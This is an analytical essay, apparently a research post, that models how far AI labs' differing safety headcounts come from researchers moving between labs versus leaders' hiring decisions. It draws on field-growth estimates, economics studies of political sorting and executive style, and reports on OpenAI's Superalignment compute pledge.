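In the example, both labs would have 50 safety staff if neither leader were worried. The concern of Alder's leader adds 20 people to her lab, 10 through hiring and 10 through recruitment. But if Birch replaces nobody, it has 40 people left, and comparing the two labs gives an effect of 30. The error is (1 − r)M, the number of people missing from Birch.

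Comparing Alder with several labs reduces the error. Suppose the 10 researchers come from four labs with 50 safety staff each, and none of the four hires replacements. Those labs now average 47.5 safety staff, so the gap between Alder and the average is 22.5, much closer to the true effect of 20. But there are only five major AI labs, which limits how many can be averaged. xAI has so few safety staff that it has almost nobody to lose, but it differs from the other labs in too many ways to represent them.

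Another option is to compare Alder with its own past. Its safety staff rose from 50 to 70, which gives the right answer of 20 if nothing else changed. At a real lab, much else changes while it recruits 20 people. Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in 2024, for example, and its safety team would probably have grown that year even if its leaders had said nothing about catastrophe.

### What moves add to the total

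The two labs together end up with:

total = 2S + D + rM

If r is zero, M does not affect the total, so Alder and Birch have 110 safety staff between them whether or not the 10 researchers move. A leader's effect is then 20 staff on her own lab, 30 on the gap and 10 on the total.

The recruitment effect still gives Alder 10 researchers it wouldn't otherwise have, and they can work on whatever its leader thinks is most urgent. But they aren't extra safety staff for the industry, because they were already doing safety work at Birch.

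When Birch replaces all 10 researchers it lost, the gap in safety staff falls from 30 to 20 and the total rises from 110 to 120. A large gap can therefore mean that a lab has not replaced the researchers who left for its rival.

The 10 replacements Birch hires add to the whole field only if they come from outside it, such as from other kinds of software research. If they come from safety nonprofits, 10 people have moved from the nonprofits to the labs. If they come from a third lab, as Jan Leike did when OpenAI hired him from DeepMind in 2021, the labs as a whole gain nobody.

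Recruiting from a rival can even lower the total number of safety staff across both labs. Suppose Alder's leader planned to hire 20 outsiders but instead hired 10 outsiders and 10 of Birch's researchers. Alder would have 70 safety staff either way, but if Birch couldn't replace the researchers it lost, the two labs would have 110 in total instead of 120.

### Shares at a small lab and a large one

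Moves also change the share of each lab's staff who work on safety, and the change is larger at a small lab than at a large one. Suppose the lab with the worried leader has 1,000 employees, the other lab has 5,000, and 5% of the staff at each work on safety before anyone moves.

| | Small lab | Large lab | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 250 of 5,000 (5.0%) | 0 |
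| Small lab fills 10 extra posts from outside | 60 of 1,010 (5.9%) | 250 of 5,000 (5.0%) | 0.9 |
| 10 researchers also move, with no replacement | 70 of 1,020 (6.9%) | 240 of 4,990 (4.8%) | 2.1 |
| 10 researchers also move, with full replacement | 70 of 1,020 (6.9%) | 250 of 5,000 (5.0%) | 1.9 |

The moves raise the small lab's share by 0.9 points but lower the large lab's by only 0.2, because 10 people are about 1% of the small lab's staff and 0.2% of the large lab's. If 10 safety researchers instead moved from the small lab to the large one at the start, the small lab's share would again change more, falling to 4.0% while the large lab's rose only to 5.2%.

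Replacement narrows the gap in shares only slightly, from 2.1 points to 1.9, whereas in the earlier example it cut the gap in headcount by a third. A comparison of shares therefore depends less on how many people the large lab replaced and more on how many the small lab gained.

The large lab still has at least 170 more safety staff than the small one after the moves. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position. On rough March 2026 figures, Anthropic has a larger share of its staff working on safety, but OpenAI has more safety staff in total. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic therefore widen the gap in shares while narrowing the gap in numbers.

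### How fast the field is growing

The supply of safety researchers has grown quickly, though the discussion so far has treated it as nearly fixed, apart from a few outsiders. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to his data gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff.

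One version of his technical list has 604 people at 67 active organizations, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's new safety group. These four labs account for 90 people, or 15% of the total. The list covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so it is much narrower than the Glass.ai count that Olson used. By this definition, Anthropic does have the largest team.

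McAleese estimated each organization's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and described the final figure as an intuitive guess. Commenters raised several problems:

- One was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating both labs. He also said his method could miss large numbers of staff who work on safety only part of the time.
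- He assumed that every organization had always been its current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the year of its founding. This inflates the early years and probably makes growth look slower than it was.
- His estimates for past years had risen with each revision. A commenter inferred that the latest count might also be too low, and that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

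McAleese said his new estimates for past years were higher partly because he had included more organizations and partly because he had assumed that organizations stayed the same size. That assumption wouldn't make the 2025 figure too low, so the commenter's correction may be too large.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by someone who helped expand the research training program MATS, gives a similar growth rate for the number of working safety researchers, about 25% a year, and says the leading AI companies grow two- or threefold in that time. At those rates, safety's share of a lab's staff would fall even if nobody moved. If 5% of a lab's staff worked on safety, and the lab doubled its staff while its safety team grew by 25%, that share would fall to 3.1%. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers are leaving or that a leader has lost interest.

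At 21% annual growth, a base of 604 technical safety staff gains about 127 people a year, many more than the handful recorded as moving between labs. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026) that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year. A team of 40 growing that fast would need 80 new people in a year. If all 15 of OpenAI's technical safety staff moved to Anthropic, they would fill fewer than a fifth of those positions. Most of the recruits would have to come from elsewhere, and many would be new to the field.

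### Newcomers who would have joined the rival

A newcomer who picks Alder over Birch affects the gap in the same way as a researcher who moves. Alder has one more person than it would have had, and Birch has one fewer unless it finds someone else. But nobody left Birch, so a record of moves doesn't include the newcomer.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have 50 safety staff and would normally hire 10 newcomers in the next year, reaching 60. Alder's leader adds 10 posts as before, which brings Alder to 70. Four researchers also move from Birch to Alder, and six newcomers who would have joined Birch choose Alder because of its leader. If Birch replaces none of these 10 people, Alder ends the year with 80 safety staff and Birch with 50. The gap is 30, the same as when all 10 were existing Birch staff.

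The records, however, show that Birch started and finished the year with 50 people, so it doesn't seem to have lost anyone overall. If the formula included only the four recorded moves, it would attribute 8 of the 30-person gap to researchers' choices and 22 to the leader's hiring. In fact, researchers' choices account for 20 and the leader's hiring for 10.

Replacement shares may differ between the two groups, because a lab can probably find another newcomer more easily than another senior researcher. If Birch replaces a quarter of the researchers who move and three-quarters of the newcomers it misses out on, the gap is:

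10 + (2 − 0.25) × 4 + (2 − 0.75) × 6 = 24.5

To use this method on real labs, a researcher would need to know where newcomers go and what they would otherwise have done. Training programs publish some data on where they go. MATS, which offers about 12 weeks of mentored safety research, reported in its call for applications to its ninth program that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, several nonprofits and other organizations. In its call for summer 2026, after training 446 people in four years, MATS again reported about 80%.

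These are the program's own figures, and it has an interest in showing that its graduates find relevant work. They also don't separate the labs from one another or from the nonprofits. If 60 of those alumni had joined Anthropic and 20 had joined OpenAI, that would suggest sorting among newcomers, but the published total would be the same if the numbers were reversed.

Anthropic also trains newcomers itself. Its Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months, and Anthropic says it is open to promising technical people regardless of experience. More than 40% of the first group later joined the company full-time, according to Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 program. How they affect the gap depends on what they would have done otherwise:

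- A fellow who would have joined OpenAI's safety staff counts toward M, as a newcomer Anthropic won from a rival. The fellow widens the gap by 2 − r and adds r to the total.
- A fellow who would have stayed in ordinary software engineering counts toward D. The fellow adds one person to Anthropic, one to the gap and one to the total.

A program open to beginners probably produces some of each. Anthropic's leaders also chose to fund the training, so some fellows who would otherwise have joined a rival may have chosen Anthropic because it trained them. Asking each new recruit what other offers they had, and what they would have done without Anthropic's, would help separate these cases.

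### Which values are plausible

The next table shows the gap for different values of M and r when the worried leader creates 10 extra posts. The figure in brackets is the share of the gap that comes from researchers' choices.

| Researchers who choose Alder over Birch (M) | Birch replaces none (r = 0) | Birch replaces half (r = 0.5) | Birch replaces all (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (17%) | 11.5 (13%) | 11 (9%) |
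| 5 | 20 (50%) | 17.5 (43%) | 15 (33%) |
| 10 | 30 (67%) | 25 (60%) | 20 (50%) |
| 20 | 50 (80%) | 40 (75%) | 30 (67%) |

In most of the table, the number of movers (M) affects the result more than the fraction of them Birch replaces (r). When Birch replaces nobody, increasing the number of movers from one to 10 raises the share of the gap due to researchers' choices from 17% to 67%. With 10 movers, going from no replacement to full replacement lowers that share from 67% to 50%.

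The recorded moves between OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough range for M. By March 2026, Anthropic had a net gain of one person from these moves, excluding John Schulman, who had joined and then left. If the eight people whose destinations were missing from Fortune's 2024 coverage all went to Anthropic and stayed, the net gain was nine. Some of them probably did, so one is likely too low. Nine could also be too low, because junior researchers can change jobs without press coverage. The range excludes Anthropic's founders.

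The replacement share is harder to estimate, and it probably varies with the type of work. Daniel Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. McAleese's figure of 15 a year later would suggest that OpenAI had replaced few of them, but Kokotajlo may have used a different definition, and McAleese may have relied on reports of Kokotajlo's estimate. An unconfirmed figure for March 2026 puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 on the broader definition, so the company was evidently able to hire people for other safety jobs. A reasonable guess is that r is low for alignment researchers and much higher for safety staff in general.

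Hiring conditions fit that guess. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers at safety organizations have money and clearly need staff but struggle to find people who are good enough. He runs a program that trains such people, so he benefits from the idea that they are scarce. Many beginners want to enter the field, however. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to the author's comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*. A lab can therefore choose from many applicants when it replaces a junior researcher, but may search for a long time to replace a senior one.

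On McAleese's narrow count, Anthropic has 25 more technical safety staff than OpenAI. If one of them had moved from OpenAI and been replaced there, that move would explain 4% of the gap. Nine such moves without replacements would explain 18 of the 25, or 72%. If those nine people had stayed at OpenAI, Anthropic would have 31 technical safety staff and OpenAI would have 24. But if McAleese's figures are half the true ones at both labs, the real gap is 50, and the same nine moves would explain only 36% of it.

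Moves between labs account for much less of the gap on the broader count of safety staff. On that count, the illustrative shares in March 2026 were 7.9% at Anthropic and 4.4% at OpenAI. If OpenAI replaced nobody who left, it would take about 41 net moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to produce the whole gap, because moving 41 people back would bring both labs to about 5.3%. If OpenAI replaced everyone who left, it would take about 55. A net gain of one to nine people would explain between 2% and 21% of the gap.

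The recorded moves could account for most of Anthropic's lead in alignment researchers, but probably for no more than about a fifth of its lead in the share of all staff who work on safety. Both estimates omit newcomers who would otherwise have joined OpenAI. These newcomers could easily outnumber the people who moved, but the public data isn't good enough to estimate their number. The rest of the gap therefore can't all be credited to decisions by Anthropic's leaders.

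### Who moves matters too

The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable. Suppose instead that the 10 strongest of each lab's 50 safety staff each do three units of useful work a year, and the others do one unit each. Each team then produces 70 units a year, 30 from the strongest 10 and 40 from the rest. Now suppose that Alder hires 10 ordinary researchers from outside, and Birch's 10 strongest researchers move to Alder.

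| | Gap in staff | Alder's work | Birch's work | Gap in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch replaces nobody | 30 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| Birch replaces all 10 with ordinary researchers | 20 | 110 | 50 | 60 |

Full replacement removes a third of the gap in staff but only a seventh of the gap in work. Birch's headcount has recovered completely, to 50 safety staff, but it has lost 20 of its original 70 units of work.

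Some departures also make it harder to hire replacements. MATS interviewed 31 lab leads and hiring managers in AI safety and identified three types of researcher, which Kidd described on the podcast. "Connectors" turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research. "Iterators" develop those lines through experiments and make up most of the field. "Amplifiers" manage people and help teams grow. Kidd said amplifiers are in especially high demand at organizations with 10 to 30 staff, because few good managers also have the necessary research experience.

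Losing a connector can end a whole line of work, as happened with most of OpenAI's interpretability research after Chris Olah left. Losing amplifiers limits how many people a lab can supervise. Suppose Birch's 50 safety staff include five managers who can each supervise 10 people. If two managers and eight researchers leave, the remaining three managers can supervise only 30 of the 37 remaining researchers. Birch then has to find new managers before it can replace the researchers who left. Kidd said that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 staff each, and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science group had 18, which suggests that neither lab has many managers to spare.

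Motivation also affects how much work people do. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker who shares the employer's mission exerts 50% more effort than the one who doesn't. If the 10 strong researchers worked 50% harder after moving to Alder, their output would rise from 30 units to 45. The two labs together would then get 15 more units of safety work from the same number of people, but all of the increase would be at Alder. That might be the wrong place for it if Birch's models were the more dangerous ones.

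Newcomers may not care about a leader's views as much as earlier recruits did. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The post's writer rejected this and said participants' technical ability had consistently improved. He thought they now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy. If the critic is even partly right, recent graduates may choose labs mainly for pay, computing power or good colleagues. A leader's professed concern would then attract a smaller share of newcomers than it did when the field was small and most people joined because they feared catastrophe.

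## Telling researchers' choices from leaders' decisions

Headcounts alone don't show whether safety staffing reflects leaders' decisions or researchers' choices. The two explanations predict different patterns in pay, vacancies, recruits, timing and shares of computing power, but the labs hold most of the data needed to compare these patterns and have published very little of it.

### Pay and headcount together

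A leader who wants extra safety staff has to attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere, which pushes pay up. If researchers already want to work for her, the lab can fill its posts for less. So if a lab has more safety staff than other labs, higher pay for equal skill suggests that the leader's demand explains the difference, while lower pay suggests that researchers' preferences do.

The two forces can also work together. Suppose Alder and Birch would each employ 50 safety researchers at $500,000 a year if neither leader were worried. At Alder, each extra $10,000 in pay attracts one more researcher but makes the lab want one fewer. Let D be the number of extra posts that the leader's concern makes her want at $500,000, and A the number of extra researchers her concern attracts at that salary. Pay settles where posts and willing researchers are equal, so:

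extra staff = (D + A) / 2

extra pay, in units of $10,000 = (D − A) / 2

| Extra posts wanted (D) | Extra researchers attracted (A) | Alder's safety staff | Alder's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 | $600,000 |
| 0 | 20 | 60 | $400,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 70 | $500,000 |
| 30 | 10 | 70 | $600,000 |

Pay distinguishes the first two rows, where the headcounts match. In the third row Alder and Birch pay the same, so someone who looked only at pay would conclude that researchers don't care about the leader, when 20 of them do. Using both headcount and pay solves this, because D equals extra staff plus extra pay, and A equals extra staff minus extra pay. But this method works only if we know how strongly researchers and labs respond to pay, and nobody appears to have measured either response for safety researchers. If Alder's leader fixed the number of posts whatever they cost, researchers' enthusiasm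 would lower pay without adding anyone to the team.

Counting shares as pay can change whether researchers' preferences or a leader's demand appears to explain a difference in safety staffing. If Alder pays $450,000 in cash and Birch pays $500,000, researchers' preferences look like the cause. But if researchers also expect Alder's shares to be worth $100,000 a year more than Birch's, Alder's expected total pay is $50,000 higher, and the leader's demand looks like the cause instead.

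Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2022), in *Politics at Work*, applied similar reasoning to political parties in Brazil. They matched workers, firms, owners and party members across the formal economy from 2002 to 2019. Depending on the year, a worker who belonged to a party was 48% to 72% more likely to work for an owner from the same party than for one from a different party. Managers who shared the owner's party earned 3.8% more than unaffiliated managers at the same firm, and blue-collar workers who shared it earned 1.5% more than their unaffiliated counterparts. They should have earned less if they were giving up pay to work for a like-minded boss. Workers from the owner's party were also less educated, so better qualifications don't explain the premium. Colonnelli and colleagues conclude that workers' preferences played a secondary role.

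Their pay comparison is less decisive than it seems because it compares colleagues. A firm that pays everyone in the same job equally can't pay less to those who like the owner. Anthropic pays similar people similarly, so a comparison within the company would show no discount even if every researcher there would have accepted lower pay. Testing for a discount at AI labs would require comparing rival offers to the same person, as Stern's study of biologists did.

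### Safety posts that stay empty

In the invented choice story, Birch's leader funded 80 safety posts but filled only 20. In the budget story, he funded 20 and filled them all. Many unfilled safety posts at a lab with an unworried leader would therefore point to researchers' choices, while a lack of openings would point to the leader's decisions.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyzed the labs' career pages for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings. Roughly 50 of those would be for research of every kind, and OpenAI was advertising about four times as many sales jobs. The analysis doesn't separate safety from other research, so it can't show which lab was looking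 harder for safety staff.

Two weaker sources count safety openings separately. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found the most safety openings at Anthropic. It found that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't hiring publicly and that the company's safety openings were for conventional security work. An unsigned, undated page, *What frontier AI labs*, lists 18 safety and alignment openings at Anthropic, about 4% of the company's total. It also lists 48 trust and safety openings at Anthropic and 58 at OpenAI. Its author thinks Anthropic has to hire for safety and compliance to sell to governments and large companies. If so, even a long list of safety openings wouldn't be good evidence that a lab's leader fears catastrophe.

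These counts suggest that staffing depended more on leaders' decisions than on researchers' choices. If OpenAI had wanted more alignment researchers and couldn't find them, it would probably have advertised. However, it might have been recruiting privately, since the people it wanted already knew one another.

A count taken on one day also mixes up two things:

openings visible = posts opened per month × months taken to fill each one

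A popular lab that opens 10 safety posts a month and takes a month to fill each will show 10 openings at a time. So will an unpopular lab that opens two a month and takes five months to fill each. Anyone could tell the two labs apart by saving their career pages every week and recording how long each listing stays up. But a listing might disappear because the lab filled the post or because it gave up, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing can lead to one hire, ten or none.

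The share of offers that researchers accept would be more useful. If each lab made 50 comparable offers and 40 people accepted at Alder but 20 at Birch, the difference would come from researchers' decisions, though those decisions could reflect pay and colleagues as well as the leader's views. No lab publishes this figure for safety roles.

### Where a growing team comes from

A safety team can grow through transfers from other teams, hires from rival labs, or newcomers. Transfers are the best sign of a leader's decision, because managers can reassign people without attracting anyone to the company. Hires from rivals better reflect researchers' preferences.

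Suppose the safety teams at two labs each grow by 30 people in a year, including 10 newcomers. The first team also gains 18 people by internal transfer and two from rival labs, while the second gains two by transfer and 18 from rivals. The first lab's leader seems to have moved staff into safety, while the second lab seems to have won researchers from its competitors. But the second lab still had to fund posts for those researchers, and its leader may have ordered the recruiting. Some of the first lab's engineers may have asked to transfer because they were worried about AI. The newcomers could fit either explanation, depending on what other offers they had.

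Departures also matter, because people who agree with their employer may stay longer. Colonnelli and colleagues found that Brazilian owners were more likely to hire members of their own party and less likely to lose them. *The Political Polarization of U.S. Firms* (2021) similarly reports that, between 2008 and 2018, top executives at large American companies were more likely to leave if their politics differed from those of most of their executive team.

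Small differences in departures can add up to a large difference in staffing. If a team hires the same number of people every year and loses a constant share, it eventually settles at:

team size = yearly hires / share who leave each year

SignalFire put two-year retention for all staff at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI, which implies that about 11% and 18% left each year. If safety researchers left at those rates and each lab hired 20 a year, Anthropic's team would settle at about 189 people and OpenAI's at about 110. Anthropic would have about 79 more safety staff even though both labs hired at the same rate, but it would have to keep paying them.

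Online profiles can show a recruit's previous employer but often not their team, because many researchers have titles such as "member of technical staff." The profiles are even less likely to show transfers between teams. The labs' payroll records would show both teams and transfers.

### What happens when a firm changes leader

Leaders' influence would be easier to see if they moved between labs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, used such moves to study executives' influence at other large American firms. They identified slightly over 500 top executives who had worked at two or more firms, for at least three years at each, and about 600 firms that had employed them.

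They first predicted each firm's decisions from its usual behavior, the year and its finances. Then they checked whether knowing who the executives were improved the predictions. On average, the executives' identities explained more than four extra percentage points of the variation between firms and years, after a statistical penalty for adding so many variables. The improvement was 11 points for acquisitions and five for research and development spending.

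Executives seemed to take their habits with them when they changed firms. If a firm carried 1% more debt than expected under one executive, that executive's next firm carried about 0.5% more. Bertrand and Schoar then tested whether the second firm had already been changing before the executive arrived. When they repeated the analysis as if each executive had arrived three years earlier, the relationship almost disappeared, which suggests that most of the change came after the real arrival.

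Even so, boards may choose executives for their habits. A board that wants to buy other companies can hire someone known for acquisitions and wait until they arrive to begin. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that firms don't pick executives at random and say they aren't trying to estimate a causal effect. An AI company's board might likewise want more safety work and appoint a leader worried about AI risk to carry it out.

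*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) addressed this by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to their firms' policies. An earlier version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. It examined departures due to death, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures.

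Other departures, which the firm or the executive may have chosen, did bring unusually large changes, especially when the firm could probably choose from more candidates. Fee and colleagues take this as evidence that leaders do affect policy, but in ways boards expect when hiring them. They also found no sign that executives carry a style from one employer to the next.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as with the managers' real careers. Much of the apparent influence of managers could therefore be a product of the statistical method.

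Bertrand and Schoar's method wouldn't work on AI labs in any case, because it can separate an executive's influence from the firm's only if the executive has worked at more than one firm. Dario Amodei, for example, has led Anthropic since its founding, so the method couldn't separate his influence from the company's.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a change of leader, since Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026. If the share of its staff working on safety changed over the next two years while other labs' shares held steady, that would be some evidence that leaders matter. But Alphabet chose both the timing and the successor, and Hassabis is still chair. Fee and colleagues' results suggest that a change in staffing after a planned handover could happen because the parent company wanted it.

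### When a leader changes position

Another test is to follow leaders who stay but change their minds. Colonnelli and colleagues tracked Brazilian business owners who switched parties. Their firms suddenly became more likely to hire members of the new party and less likely to hire members of the old one. Social networks probably don't explain such a sudden shift, because owners keep most of their friends when they change party. The result can't entirely rule out workers' choices, though, because job seekers may hear about the switch too.

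The order of events could help separate researchers' choices from leaders' decisions. Suppose a leader becomes less concerned about catastrophe and weakens a safety commitment, and safety staffing then shrinks. If her decisions explain the drop, funded safety posts should fall first and headcount later. If researchers' preferences explain it, applications should fall or resignations rise while the number of funded posts stays the same.

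In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development, which would be a good case to study. With monthly figures, Anthropic could borrow Bertrand and Schoar's idea of pretend dates, testing other months as if the change had happened then. Suppose that, over two years, more safety staff resigned in the month after the change than in any other month. If resignations were unrelated to the change, that month would rank first out of 24 about 4% of the time. One lab's history is therefore more useful than a single comparison of five labs.

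Timing can still mislead, because staff may hear about a decision months before the public does and resign before it is announced, so their resignations would seem to precede the decision. A leader may also cut a team's budget because its members are already leaving. Dated internal documents would be better evidence of when a decision was made than the date of its announcement.

### Whether workers or employers do the selecting

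*Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) matched online résumés with voter records for 34.5 million people. Democrats' and Republicans' coworkers were 10% more likely to share their party than local party membership would predict. Workers might have chosen like-minded workplaces or adopted their colleagues' politics after joining.

To separate these explanations, the economists compared people who made similar job moves before and after 2016. Someone who moved in 2015 could have picked up their new colleagues' politics by 2016, while someone who moved in 2017 had not yet met theirs. If the later mover already resembled their future colleagues in 2016, selection was the likely reason. The workplace's influence accounted for about 22% of the relationship between workers' and workplaces' politics, and selection accounted for the rest.

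Surveying safety researchers before they start at a lab would allow the same comparison only if each year's recruits resembled the previous year's, which is doubtful at a fast-growing lab.

It also wouldn't show "who, if anyone, is doing the selecting," as Chinoy and Koenen write of their own estimate. Employers might prefer certain applicants, workers might prefer certain employers, or both might rely on the same circle of friends. A small field like AI safety probably depends heavily on personal networks. A lab could then gain safety staff because its researchers recruit people they know, even if nobody gives much thought to the leader.

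Chinoy and Koenen measured workers' preferences with a survey that showed people job advertisements with different wording and pay. The median Democrat would give up 2.9% of salary for advertisements that emphasized liberal values, and the median Republican would give up 2.4% to avoid them. A quarter of each group would give up at least twice as much. In a second survey, workers would give up 8% to 10% of salary to avoid a company that donated to the opposing party. In Chinoy and Koenen's model, these preferences were enough to produce about as much political segregation as they saw in the real data.

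Colonnelli and colleagues tested whether employers in Brazil favor applicants who share their politics. They asked 150 business owners to rate invented résumés that hinted at different political views. In return, the owners received real résumés matched to their preferences. Owners rated applicants from their own party higher. In a separate survey, 29% of owners admitted considering applicants' politics.

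The American evidence shows that workers' preferences can produce sorting without employers' help, while in the Brazilian evidence employers play the larger role. Neither finding necessarily applies to AI labs. The pair of experiments is more useful. In one, hiring managers could rate invented applicants who differ only in how much they worry about catastrophe. In the other, safety researchers could choose between invented jobs whose leaders differ in the same way. The five labs may have too few hiring managers for precise results, and those managers might guess the purpose. Researchers are easier to reach, since hundreds work outside the labs or are in training programs.

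### Computing power and control over releases

Researchers who change labs bring their skills and ideas, but not their old lab's computer chips or any authority they had there to delay a dangerous product. If leaders' concern explains safety staffing, labs with worried leaders should also give safety staff more computing power and more authority to delay products. If researchers' choices are the whole explanation, a lab might have more safety staff without setting aside more computing power for them.

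Suppose Alder has 80 safety researchers and Birch has 20, and both labs have the same total computing power and give 5% of it to safety work. Each researcher at Alder then has a quarter as much as one at Birch, which suggests that researchers joined Alder without a larger commitment from its leader. If Alder gave safety work 20%, researchers at both labs would have the same amount each, and the leader's decisions would be more likely to explain Alder's larger safety staff.

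OpenAI made an unusually specific promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got what the company had promised. According to Quartz, which relied partly on Kahn's reporting, leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

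Comparing 20% with 1% to 2% may exaggerate the shortfall. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept acquiring more. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then. The pledge would be 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI used 250 units in the first year, those five would be 2% of that year's use. OpenAI has also described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, so work outside the team could count toward it.

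The refused requests are therefore better evidence than the percentages. Jan Leike supported that part of the account under his own name, saying in a post quoted by The Blaze that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing resources.

The refusals also came before the departures. According to OODA Loop, they were one of the reasons several team members resigned. But Leike described a longer disagreement over the company's priorities, so we can't tell whether he would have stayed if he had received the chips.

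If he would have stayed at OpenAI had its leaders decided differently, his move to Anthropic depended on both their decision and his own preference for a lab that would support his work. The gap formula counts the move entirely as a researcher's choice. There is no single correct way to divide it between the two causes, because it would not have happened without both.

A lab may also devote a large share of its computing power to safety because its many safety researchers persuaded a leader to provide it. And labs can stretch the definition of safety. Tech Brew quotes Altman saying that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects," and people could disagree about which projects count.

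Safety staff's control over releases is harder to measure. A lab could publish how many launches its safety staff objected to and how many of those it then delayed or changed. But few objections might mean that its products were safe, or that employees were afraid to object. A formal right to block a release would also be weak evidence of control if nobody had ever used it against a profitable product.

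### Results so far and the data that labs could publish

| Test | Verdict so far | Data a lab could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and headcount | None, because comparable job offers aren't public | Average difference in cash and shares between its offers and rivals' offers to the same researchers |
| Openings and hires | Weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders weren't seeking many alignment researchers | Safety posts funded, time taken to fill them, and offers made and accepted |
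| Sources of growth | None, because profiles rarely show teams or transfers | Yearly transfers, hires from rivals, newcomers and departures |
| Change of leader | None, because the labs have had too few changes | Safety staff each quarter before and after a handover |
| Change of position | None, although Anthropic's 2026 policy change is a good case | Monthly safety budgets, applications and resignations |
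| Who does the selecting | Outside AI, evidence that both workers and employers can cause sorting | Results of experiments with its hiring managers and applicants |
| Computing power | At OpenAI, refused requests came before resignations, so leaders' decisions probably influenced researchers' choices | Computing power that safety teams requested and received |
| Control over releases | None | Launches that safety staff opposed, and what the lab did next |
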